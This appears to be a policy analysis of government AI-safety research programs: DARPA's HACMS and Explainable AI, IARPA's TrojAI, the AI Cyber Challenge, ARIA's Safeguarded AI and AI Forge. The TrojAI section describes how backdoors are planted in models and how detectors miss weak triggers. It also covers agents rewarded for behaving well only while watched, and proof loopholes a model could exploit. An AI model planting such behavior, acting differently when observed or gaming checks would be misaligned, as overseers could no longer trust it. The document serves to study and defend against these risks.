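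Other differences make the results harder to apply to AI safety research. The average ARPA-E project received $2.3 million over about three years, and its program director could change its milestones. An Air Force winner got $50,000 to write a report. The award's main value may have been the introduction to a buyer, but a university team working on a basic problem in AI safety has no product to sell.

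Open calls also work only if someone outside the agency already has a reason to work on the problem. The gap between open and narrow awards on military contracts was 16.4 points for firms outside the defense industry and 9.4 points for all firms, which suggests that openness works best when a technology has civilian customers. Tools for checking software have such customers, but nobody yet sells a way to control a system more capable than its overseers. An open call on that subject might mostly attract companies that could describe their existing products as safe. Judging the call by venture capital and patents would make this worse, since investors fund whatever sells, including greater capability.

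For AI safety, the evidence therefore favors calls that state a problem broadly, plus a smaller open call for answers the agency has not thought of. The Air Force went much further, aiming to spend 80 percent of its SBIR budget on open topics. An agency with little idea which safety problems matter most would have good reason to rely more on open topics, but one that has found a neglected problem would lose much of its purpose by not naming it in its calls.

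An ARPA-style agency would struggle to compare open calls with targeted programs as the Air Force did. The Air Force study worked because scores alone decided who won, and program managers at DARPA and ARPA-E are free to ignore scores. A manager could keep that freedom and still get a fair comparison by identifying a few proposals that seem equally good, drawing lots to decide which to fund, and tracking the losers as closely as the winners. If the agency did this in both its open calls and its targeted programs, it could learn which adds more.

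## What programs on trustworthy AI and verified software achieved

Portfolio evaluations are little help in designing an AI safety program because few of the projects they cover concern AI safety. Four finished programs are more relevant. DARPA's HACMS program paid teams to put formally verified software into drones and other vehicles, and its Explainable AI program paid teams to build models whose decisions people could understand. IARPA's TrojAI program funded ways to detect behavior planted in AI models, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws. For each program, it is useful to know what problem the agency set, how it measured success, what the teams found and who uses the results now.

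### Verified software in a drone

In 2011, academic researchers took over a car's software without touching the car. One method was a doctored song on a CD, which played normally on a computer but gave them control when played in the car. DARPA responded to such attacks with the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, initially ran. DARPA wanted software that worked correctly and met suitable safety and security requirements.

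Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that DARPA measured success by hiring professional attackers, the Red Team, and giving them six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The Red Team could attack only remotely, and DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly. They started with the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They attacked again at the end of each 18-month phase.

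In the first phase, the teams rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved three things about it. The code was memory-safe, which rules out attacks that make a program use memory it should not access. The quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. Any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach its motor controller. After six weeks, the Red Team had not broken in.

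Few manufacturers can replace all their software, so the teams made the next test more realistic by adding an unverified camera application running on Linux. They separated it from the flight-critical code with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose developers had proved it correct. DARPA then gave the Red Team administrator rights on the Linux side. The Red Team destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not escape the Linux partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing reworked the software of an unmanned helicopter in the same way, and the safety pilot on board noticed no difference in handling.

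None of the proofs covered whether the autopilot chose a sensible route or the camera system identified objects correctly. An attacker could still jam the radio, steal valid credentials or exploit faulty hardware. In the last phase, the teams addressed part of this by proving that a small module correctly keeps the helicopter inside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither a malicious maintenance worker nor a camera loaded with hostile software could make the helicopter leave that area. ARIA has since used HACMS as a precedent for its Safeguarded AI program.

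Fisher and her co-authors were describing a program they had helped to run, and six weeks without a break-in does not prove that nobody could break in. Still, the comparison is strong because attackers with the same access had broken into every vehicle before the work began.

The labor required was the main obstacle to wider use. Designing and writing seL4's roughly 10,000 lines took two person-years, and proving them correct took another 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues advise verifying only the code that protects everything else, and writing that code together with its proof. They also warn that a proof's guarantees depend on its assumptions. When researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found faults even in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The faults were in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. The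 researchers found no errors in the part that the proof covered, after six years of processor time.

The direct military results were modest. DARPA's teams studied how to apply the methods to ground robots, satellites, ship controls and weapon systems, and some studies included a partial demonstration. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits the program with a clause in a defense law that told the Defense Department to study such methods. Fisher and colleagues had hoped military buyers would begin to require proofs, a much bigger step. The quadcopter's code and seL4 are open source, and a foundation has looked after seL4 since 2020.

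AI systems have since learned to write such proofs, so the 11 person-years are no longer a good guide to how much work a verified component would take. Writing the specification remains the harder part, and some specifications are much harder to write than others. Fisher and colleagues note that a correct compiler is easy to define, since the translated program must behave like the original, but that nobody can define a correct microkernel concisely.

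### Explanations for people who use AI

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to the agency's own retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm et al.). The program aimed to help people understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

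Gunning's briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set out two test areas, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, a person decides whether to accept a model's recommendation, such as which photographs show a certain kind of vehicle. In autonomy, a person decides when to rely on a machine that acts by itself. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, divides the work into building more explainable models, designing interfaces to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

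Some teams trained neural networks to attach labels to their internal features, so that a network's output could include "fur" and "whiskers" as the reasons for classifying a picture as a cat. Some used models with a structure that people can follow, such as decision trees. Others left the original model unchanged and observed how its output changed when they altered the input, which let them draw a heat map of the pixels that affected the result.

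Judging an explanation is harder than producing one. Suppose a model's recommendations are right 80 times out of 100. An analyst who accepts all of them gets 80 right without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it helps the analyst spot some of the 20 bad ones. If it only makes the analyst more confident in all 100, it raises satisfaction without improving decisions. DARPA therefore planned to measure people's task performance, their understanding of the system, and their satisfaction with the explanations. In the teams' studies, people generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their decisions mainly on tasks hard enough that they needed help.

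In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found another problem with heat maps. When they scrambled the internal settings of trained image models, some popular methods still drew almost the same map. Such a map can look convincing even though it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, so a user's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is true.

The program ended a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its methods suit a model that picks one answer from a short list, such as a type of vehicle or a decision on a loan, but they are poorly suited to today's large models. A heat map of the words that mattered most can't explain a 2,000-word report, let alone several hours of work by an AI agent that runs programs and writes its own notes. Large models can also write fluent explanations of their answers, but an explanation may not match how the model reached its answer, and users may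 find it even more persuasive than a heat map.

DARPA's approach to testing has lasted better, because anyone can still give people an explanation and check whether it helps them make better decisions. The attempts to label a network's internal features also resemble current interpretability research on language models.

### Detecting planted behavior

TrojAI, which ran from 2020, was the real version of the imaginary program on planted flaws. IARPA first asked for tools to detect whether somebody had tampered with a finished model. In 2022 it extended the program to more kinds of AI and to removing the planted behavior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the program from the perspective of the agency, its testers and its teams.

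The US standards institute, NIST, ran most of the testing. The testers trained 19,264 models over the program, about half of them with planted behavior. In each round, NIST released some models for practice and kept others hidden. Teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on the hidden models, and the scores went on a public leaderboard. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours, they could tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error. For most rounds, NIST kept another hidden set to check for this.

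IARPA had to change how it scored the detectors. The original measure heavily penalized confident wrong answers, so teams learned to cap their stated confidence, which took time they could have spent improving detection. The later measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

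Two detection methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal settings without running the model. It is fast, but it worked much worse on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion works backward from a model to find an input that would make it misbehave. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, especially in later rounds with larger models. Detectors built for images usually failed on text until their teams did a lot more work on them.

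The rounds changed as AI developed. In June 2020, NIST tested image classifiers, with 1,000 models for practice and 100 in the main hidden set. Later rounds covered models that answer questions, sort safe PDF files from malicious ones, or steer a simulated agent. By April 2024, the rounds tested language models, with 12 for practice and 12 hidden. IARPA had cut the practice sets to encourage detectors that need fewer examples, but large models were also harder to produce in quantity.

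In the April 2024 round, four teams correctly separated the tampered models from the clean ones among 12 hidden language models. If six of the 12 were tampered with, random guessing would achieve this once in 924 tries, so the detectors were clearly picking up a difference between the two groups. But a detector that raises no false alarms on six clean models could still raise them on almost 40 percent of clean models in general, and even 1 percent was too high for buyers in the imaginary program.

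The testers then tried the same four detectors on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The detectors' performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to about the level of guessing. An unreliable trigger is still useful to an attacker who can try it many times. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, weaker triggers had made much less difference, lowering the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

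Detection also depended on how the testers had planted the behavior. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to recognize it. The best probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the model had been taught to produce the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere after it. An agency that plants its own flaws can therefore make its test easier without meaning to, while a real attacker has good reason to choose the version that is harder to detect.

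A model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. These "natural" trojans made some clean models look tampered with, causing false alarms throughout the program. Reese and colleagues count them as a useful discovery, since the same tools might find and fix weaknesses that nobody planted.

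There may also be a limit to what any detector can find. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find just by running the model on chosen inputs.

Removing planted behavior proved harder than detecting it. IARPA scored removal methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success that a method eliminated by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it kept, so a method that achieved 90 percent on both would score 0.81. On image classifiers, simple pruning of the network scored 0.52, while one team's system for rejecting suspicious inputs scored 0.79. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove such behavior completely or be certain of having done so.

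The testers also tried to study deception that nobody had planted. They set up simple simulated worlds that rewarded an agent for behaving well while watched and badly afterward. No agent learned to do this by itself, although the testers could easily plant the behavior. Planted behavior is therefore a convenient stand-in for deception, but TrojAI did not show that a detector trained on planted behavior would catch deception that an agent learned by itself.

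TrojAI also led one group of testers to enter a 2024 interpretability contest that tested explanations better than a satisfaction survey would. The organizers had planted 16 triggers in an image classifier. Contestants used their tools to produce pictures of the triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. Because the organizers knew the right answers, they could score the pictures by whether people identified the triggers, not by how convincing the pictures looked. With the testers' entry, 92 percent of people recognized a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5 percent recognized a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. The entry still had the second-best average.

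NIST's public models and leaderboard are the program's most reusable output. Reese and colleagues say that the models have become a standard benchmark, but that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped. The detectors have fallen behind current AI products. The largest models tested had 9 billion parameters, and the program did not cover reasoning models or AI agents. An attacker can now use a topic such as computer science as the trigger, which leaves no fixed phrase to search for. The report describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. It recommends that organizations also check where models came from and monitor them in use.

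### A prize contest for repairing software

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Of the 42 teams in the semifinal, seven advanced and received $2 million each, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million and required teams to agree to release their systems as a condition of accepting it.

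For the final, the organizers planted most of the 63 flaws themselves in copies of real C and Java programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *SoK*, a study by competitors and organizers. Each system ran for about 143 hours with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of access to commercial AI models. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a repair, and these rewards shrank to half by the deadline. The organizers tested every repair against the triggering inputs all the teams had found, so a narrow fix was likely to fail.

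The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 of 59 and repaired 15, but the flaws and rules were different, so comparing the two rounds doesn't give a reliable measure of progress. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures for each finalist.

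| Team | Score | Spending in the final | Repairs submitted | Share of repairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 63 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 4 | 75% |
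| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 3 | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to reliability, so the scores are a weaker measure of the teams' AI than they seem. Trail of Bits and Theori did well early and then nearly stopped scoring, probably because one large program filled their disks. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, could have found 34 of the 63 flaws alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. AI models helped most where an input had to follow a complicated format or where the organizers had shown which code was new.

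The contest also showed how easily a repair can pass its tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two simple AI repair tools and kept the repairs that passed every automatic check. Experts then rejected 20 of the 53 repairs from one tool and 26 of the 57 from the other. Some repairs put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause, and others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. Even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits got 16 to 21 percent of their repairs wrong. An agency that relied on automatic checks alone would have overstated every system's success.

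DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task looks too low. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the seven teams spent $359,000 in the final. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply about 430 correct submissions and about 100 correct repairs, so the spending comes to more than $800 per correct submission, or roughly $3,600 per correct repair. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one team sent in more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. These sums leave out two years of development and the prizes. A $3,600 repair may still be a bargain for a serious flaw, but the systems compare less favorably on cost with human experts than DARPA's figure suggests.

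The systems found real flaws as well as planted ones. DARPA initially announced 18 real flaws. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27 issues, though some did not count as security problems under the affected project's own rules. The teams have kept using their tools. Fuzzing Brain's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

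All seven finalists agreed to make their code public, but releasing the code did not make it easy to use. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems relied on large cloud budgets, which volunteers who maintain free software don't have. Team Atlanta's OSS-CRS, which lets people run the contest's methods elsewhere, joined the Open Source Security Foundation in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Attackers can also use the released tools to look for flaws, but Zhang and colleagues argue that defenders benefit more because the systems also write repairs.

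Commercial models have since caught up with much of this. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as a sign of how much AI models had improved at finding and repairing flaws. They expect future systems to need less of the elaborate machinery that the finalists built around weaker models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the contest $350,000 in credits, so they were already interested and might have developed similar tools without it. But they had less reason to publish seven complete systems or pay for a neutral test.

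### Later programs, and which targets lasted

Reese and colleagues expect other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue TrojAI's work. DARPA's GARD program funded defenses against doctored inputs, such as a patterned patch that hides a vehicle from an image classifier, and in 2024 DARPA began passing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. SABER, from 2025, aims to attack military AI systems to expose their weak points before an enemy does. PROVERS, the closest successor to HACMS, is meant to let engineers without special training use formal verification. If these last three programs run for the usual three to five years, they are still in progress in 2026, and it is too early to compare their results with those of the four finished programs.

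Of those four, HACMS and the AI Cyber Challenge set the targets that remain most useful. Anyone can check whether attackers took over a vehicle or whether an input triggers a flaw. These checks work however the defenders built their system, so an agency could set the same targets today for software written by AI agents, with other AI agents as the attackers. Newer models would find more of the AI Cyber Challenge's planted flaws, but the organizers could plant harder ones without changing the rules.

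Targets tied to one kind of model soon became outdated. Explainable AI's methods suited models that choose a label, and TrojAI's detectors suited the models in each round. NIST's testing arrangement stayed useful longer than the individual detectors because testers could keep adding new models. Adding models becomes expensive as they grow, and the hidden test sets shrank, so the last scores were the least precise.

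However, checkable events cover only part of what people want from a system. The HACMS attackers never had to judge whether the drone was flying to the right place, and experts still had to read the contest's repairs because automatic checks were not enough. Even less of what people want can be checked when the system is a model that should pursue its users' intended goals.

The comparison also favors HACMS because it started from more mature research, an advantage unrelated to its target. DARPA approved the program partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed, which gave the agency some confidence that verified software could work. Research on planted behavior had only just begun when TrojAI started, and over the next four years IARPA changed the program's score, its kinds of model and finally part of its goal.

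## How ARIA redirected its Safeguarded AI program

The four finished programs each had a fairly narrow target, but ARIA gave Safeguarded AI a much broader one. It committed £59 million to show that AI could run critical systems, such as an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped success would lead governments and companies to agree that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By mid-2026, ARIA had canceled two of the program's funding calls and shifted its effort to tools for formal verification and to cybersecurity.

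### The 2024 plan

David Dalrymple, the program's first director, set out the plan in a February 2024 thesis. He thought the usual ways of checking an AI model could not establish that it was safe. Evaluators ask a model a fixed list of questions and count the unsafe answers, or skilled testers try to provoke bad behavior. Both methods can find problems, but finding none proves little about situations nobody tested.

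Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every plausible situation. ARIA compared such a limit to the guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Few researchers were working on these limits for AI, because most thought them impossible or impractical.

ARIA organized the program to answer three objections. The first was that nobody could define safety mathematically, so one group of teams would build a tool for engineers to describe their own systems. The second was that an AI system with a safety proof would perform too poorly to compete, so an £18 million machine learning effort would train a controller that had such a proof and outperformed existing ones. The third was that nobody would use such a system, so teams in industries such as energy would put one into service. Nine teams won funding for the first phase of this applied work,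 according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

### How the gatekeeper would work

Suppose an AI system is to decide how much electricity each power station on a grid should produce. The gatekeeper would let it do so only after four steps.

1. *A model of the world.* AI models and human engineers write a mathematical description of the grid, including how demand, weather and equipment failures might vary. People review every change to it.
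2. *A specification.* They state which outcomes are acceptable. One of Dalrymple's examples limits to 1 in 10,000 the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. *A proof.* Developers train a controller for the grid, and an AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every plausible starting condition.
4. *A check.* A simple program, which is itself formally verified, checks the proof. If the proof fails, the controller stays out of service while the search continues.

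While the controller runs, software compares grid readings with the mathematical description and flags anything the description does not allow for. If the system cannot verify the controller's next action, it switches to a backup that is less efficient but safe in more situations.

This design lets people use a powerful AI model without trusting it, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever produced them. As with the HACMS proofs, the guarantee depends on its assumptions, which here include the world model, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) explains. If the world model omitted the risk of ice bringing down power lines, the proof would still pass, but ice could cause the grid to fail.

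The wording of the example specification also matters. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to each day, the probability of harm over a year could be as high as 3.65 percent. A controller that did nothing while a blackout spread would meet the specification, because it covers only harm that doing nothing would have avoided. Engineers would therefore need a second specification for how well the controller does its job.

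### The case for international agreement

A gatekeeper for one grid would not make AI safe in general. Dalrymple hoped that it would help persuade the countries and companies developing powerful AI to use it only inside guarded systems. Dalrymple's revised thesis modeled their choice as a game between two players. A player who accepts the restriction earns less for some years, until the guarded systems have made the world safe enough to lift it. The share of AI's economic value that the player keeps is

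1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − 1/1.0533^*T*)

where *T* is the number of years the restriction lasts and *a* is the fraction of unrestricted AI's income that guarded systems earn in that time. The 1.0533 discounts later income at 5.33 percent a year, the US interest rate when Dalrymple wrote.

Dalrymple guessed that people expected 30 years of restriction at 3 percent of the income. A player would then keep about 23 percent of the value, and in the model neither player wants an agreement. After a successful program, people might expect 13 years at 6 percent. A player would then keep about 54 percent, and each would do best by cooperating if the other did.

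Almost all of that improvement comes from the shorter wait, since a player would still keep 52 percent with 13 years and the old 3 percent. ARIA therefore mainly needed to convince people that guarded AI could do its job soon, and to convince them before unguarded AI became too useful to give up.

The model also depends on how dangerous the players think unrestricted AI is. If they consider a catastrophe unlikely, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking the agreement. Running an electricity grid safely would not have changed anyone's estimate of that danger.

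### Two canceled calls

ARIA planned to give the £18 million to one non-profit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to ARIA. In November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed, it called off the selection.

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, that the program would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized this was possible and quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, who approved.

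Dalrymple now expected AI companies to produce many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's money. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests the length of tasks AI can complete, showed the same pattern across the last four or five models.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for guarded AI in physical systems. ARIA said the program had relied on the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that progress had proved this wrong. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper constrains only the people who choose to use it.

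ARIA let the teams already working on applications finish their projects and considered extending a few. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Because these teams have no second phase to apply to, they depend on their industrial partners or another funder to put the results into use.

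### The May 2026 plan

Dalrymple became an adviser to the program, and Ammann took over as director. In the new thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million to the verification tools, which the program aims to finish by the end of 2027. Today's proof software mostly suits people working at human speed. ARIA wants a shared database that many AI agents can work in at once and that stores a theorem only if its proof has passed the checker.

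The tools should also handle systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, such as a neural network that controls a grid. For these systems, an AI model can search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the desired property. One kind of certificate is a quantity that keeps falling until the grid reaches a steady state, which proves that the grid will settle down. Finding such a quantity can be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

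Ammann also gave up on the gatekeeper agreement as a near-term goal. The thesis says that "timely international consensus" has become less likely, and that the program will instead work on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. Ammann links to measurements of the speed of AI progress by METR and the research group Epoch AI. The thesis offers no comparable evidence that agreement has become less likely, although that judgment did more to change the program's purpose.

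ARIA also later moved the program to a different opportunity space. In June 2026, ARIA still listed it under "Mathematics for Safe AI", but by December it was under "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

### Builders and attackers

ARIA published the new applications call on May 20, 2026, offering £20 million for cybersecurity. In one track, three to six building teams would each receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to write important software and prove key security properties of it. In the other, one independent team would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack everything the builders produced.

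One suggested target is SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A single flaw in SSH software can give intruders control of millions of machines. A team would rebuild the part that receives messages from people who have not logged in, and prove that no sequence of bytes can let an unauthorized person in. The attackers would then look for what the proof had missed, such as a gap in the specification or a false assumption about the hardware.

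The work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component while the attackers watch, and the attackers then have a week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose the next target with ARIA. This lets ARIA raise its demands each cycle as AI improves, without canceling a funding call.

ARIA expects a team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Seven cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so a team could spend up to £1.4 million, roughly half of an average award. The program is therefore partly a test of how much verified software a given budget can produce when AI does most of the work.

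By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, more than it had first offered. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open to new building teams, and an application round closed on October 31, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams that started on schedule in September have finished only one cycle, which is too little to judge them by.

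### Whether ARIA was right to change course

The case for canceling the machine learning effort is strong. If AI companies were about to produce the same abilities, ARIA would have spent 31 percent of the program's budget on work that would mostly have happened without it, contrary to its own criteria for a program. Dalrymple also explained the reasons in public and acted before ARIA had committed the money.

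METR's evidence was relevant but indirect, because METR mainly measures software tasks. The canceled effort aimed to describe the real world mathematically, reason consistently about that description, verify that a plan is safe, and train controllers that could pass such a check. AI companies have commercial reasons to pursue the first two goals. It is less clear that they would train a certified controller for a power grid, and Dalrymple said only that "many" of the abilities would come by default.

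A 2025 benchmark that ARIA cited in its cybersecurity call was a better indicator. In it, existing AI models tried to produce programs with proofs from 12,504 written specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. These results support the decision for software, but the benchmark did not cover physical systems or require the models to write the specifications themselves.

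Four people at ARIA made the decision in a conversation and a call, which was perhaps too fast. ARIA could have waited for the applications, which would have shown whether any team had a plan that companies were unlikely to copy. But applicants would then have finished long proposals that ARIA expected to reject. On balance, stopping early was reasonable, though it would be easier to defend if ARIA had said in advance what level of AI progress would make the award unnecessary.

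The loss of the original goal is more serious. A gatekeeper limits what a powerful AI system may do, while secure software limits what an intruder, human or AI, can do. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent permission to make payments, and the agent starts pursuing a goal that nobody intended. A proof that the bank's login system is secure would not stop the agent, because it doesn't need to break in.

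The new plan also relies more on AI companies to make their models trustworthy. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", because AI's help with verification depends on it. Under the 2024 plan, ARIA would have funded a non-profit with a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits to humanity exceeded the risks, but nobody in the new program has that job.

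Supporters of the change can reply that resilience was always part of the plan. Dalrymple wanted guarded AI to help defend humanity against "rogue" systems, and one of the new projects, a verified barrier around an AI agent, would directly serve that purpose. The agreement might also have failed whatever ARIA did, since £59 million is a small sum for changing how the world's largest companies deploy AI. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems, although little time remains before the program ends.

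Cybersecurity is a more crowded field than the one ARIA left. In October 2026, the UK government put £130 million into AI cyber defense (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). DARPA's PROVERS program funds verified software, and AI companies already search for flaws. ARIA can still claim a gap because most of this effort goes into finding and fixing flaws one at a time, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. But proofs will not prevent every attack. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on software alone, without tricks such as phishing. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes that better AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

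Canceling the machine learning award was a responsible way to manage public money. Replacing the gatekeeper with cybersecurity changed the program's aim, and most of the cybersecurity work would be worth doing even if AI systems always pursued the goals their makers intended. The full £59 million therefore should not count as UK spending on keeping powerful AI under control.

### Letting AI companies train on the tools

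ARIA always meant to publish the verification tools. Under the 2024 plan, publishing them would let rival countries and companies check the proofs behind each other's AI systems. ARIA planned to keep the machine learning work secret because Dalrymple believed that it "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as prevent accidents. ARIA has canceled that work and now hopes that AI companies will use the verification tools to train their models.

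In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple called this a "win-win". Companies want hard new tasks for training, and ARIA's tools and examples would supply them. Models that learned to write proofs with the tools would make the tools more useful to everyone else.

The main safety gain is that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests. Suppose a model is trained to write a program that sorts lists, and the result is checked on ten examples. The model could store the ten answers and pass. This wouldn't work if it had to prove that the program sorts every possible list. Models trained with proofs might write more reliable code, and banks or hospitals could demand proofs that are now too expensive.

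A model can still cheat in other ways. If the specification says only that the output must be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Training on weak specifications could teach a model to look for loopholes. Flaws in the checker carry the same risk. ARIA warns that AI will "relentlessly find" them, which is one reason it wants teams to verify the proof software itself.

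The capability gain comes from the same training. A model that gets better at proving things about programs probably gets better at reasoning about programs in general, including finding their weaknesses. It may also get better at mathematics.

The size of this gain depends on how much the companies need ARIA's tools. Dalrymple canceled the £18 million award because he expected the companies to develop many of the abilities anyway. If he is right, the tools will add little capability, but the benefit of companies training on them will also be small. If the tools are as valuable to companies as he suggested, both effects could be large, and ARIA would have good reason to test for capability spillover before each release.

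ARIA could publish the tools but hold back ready-made training tasks. That would help defenders and leave companies to do more of the work themselves. But holding back the tasks would delay companies only slightly, because ARIA requires the cybersecurity teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, which a company could turn into training tasks. The requirement makes sense because buyers cannot trust a security proof that outsiders cannot inspect.

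## How DARPA and the NSF set the questions for AI Forge

AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF launched in June 2026, began as a recommendation in a White House plan, whereas ARIA's program grew out of one director's thesis. AI companies and government officials then agreed on AI Forge's questions. The program pays university teams to study interpretability, human control of AI systems and resistance to attack, so it covers more of AI safety than HACMS, Explainable AI or TrojAI did. DARPA justifies it almost entirely on military grounds.

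### From a White House plan to 15 challenges

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a program on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Breaking Defense, the administration reasoned that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

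The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* reports that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan. Earlier that year, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, and the administration then renamed the government's AI Safety Institute CAISI. The center now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs AI Forge's website.

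Tying the research to national security probably helped it survive in this climate. People who work on AI safety policy welcomed the recommendation. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a think tank, also asked for work on subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between AI agents. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the proposed research would help secure the most advanced models.

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's report, *AI Forge*, followed in June and lists 15 challenges, five on each of the three subjects. One of them is O'Brien's topic, protecting a group of AI agents when an enemy has taken over some of its members. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

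| | Program designed by one manager | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Usually the manager's idea | White House plan |
| Choice of questions | Manager, after talking to researchers | Agreement among companies and agencies |
| Target | Often a single number | 15 questions without numerical targets |
| Selection of projects | Manager recommends, a senior official decides | Governing council led by DARPA and the NSF |
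| Response to new developments | Manager changes milestones | Organizers rewrite the list of questions |

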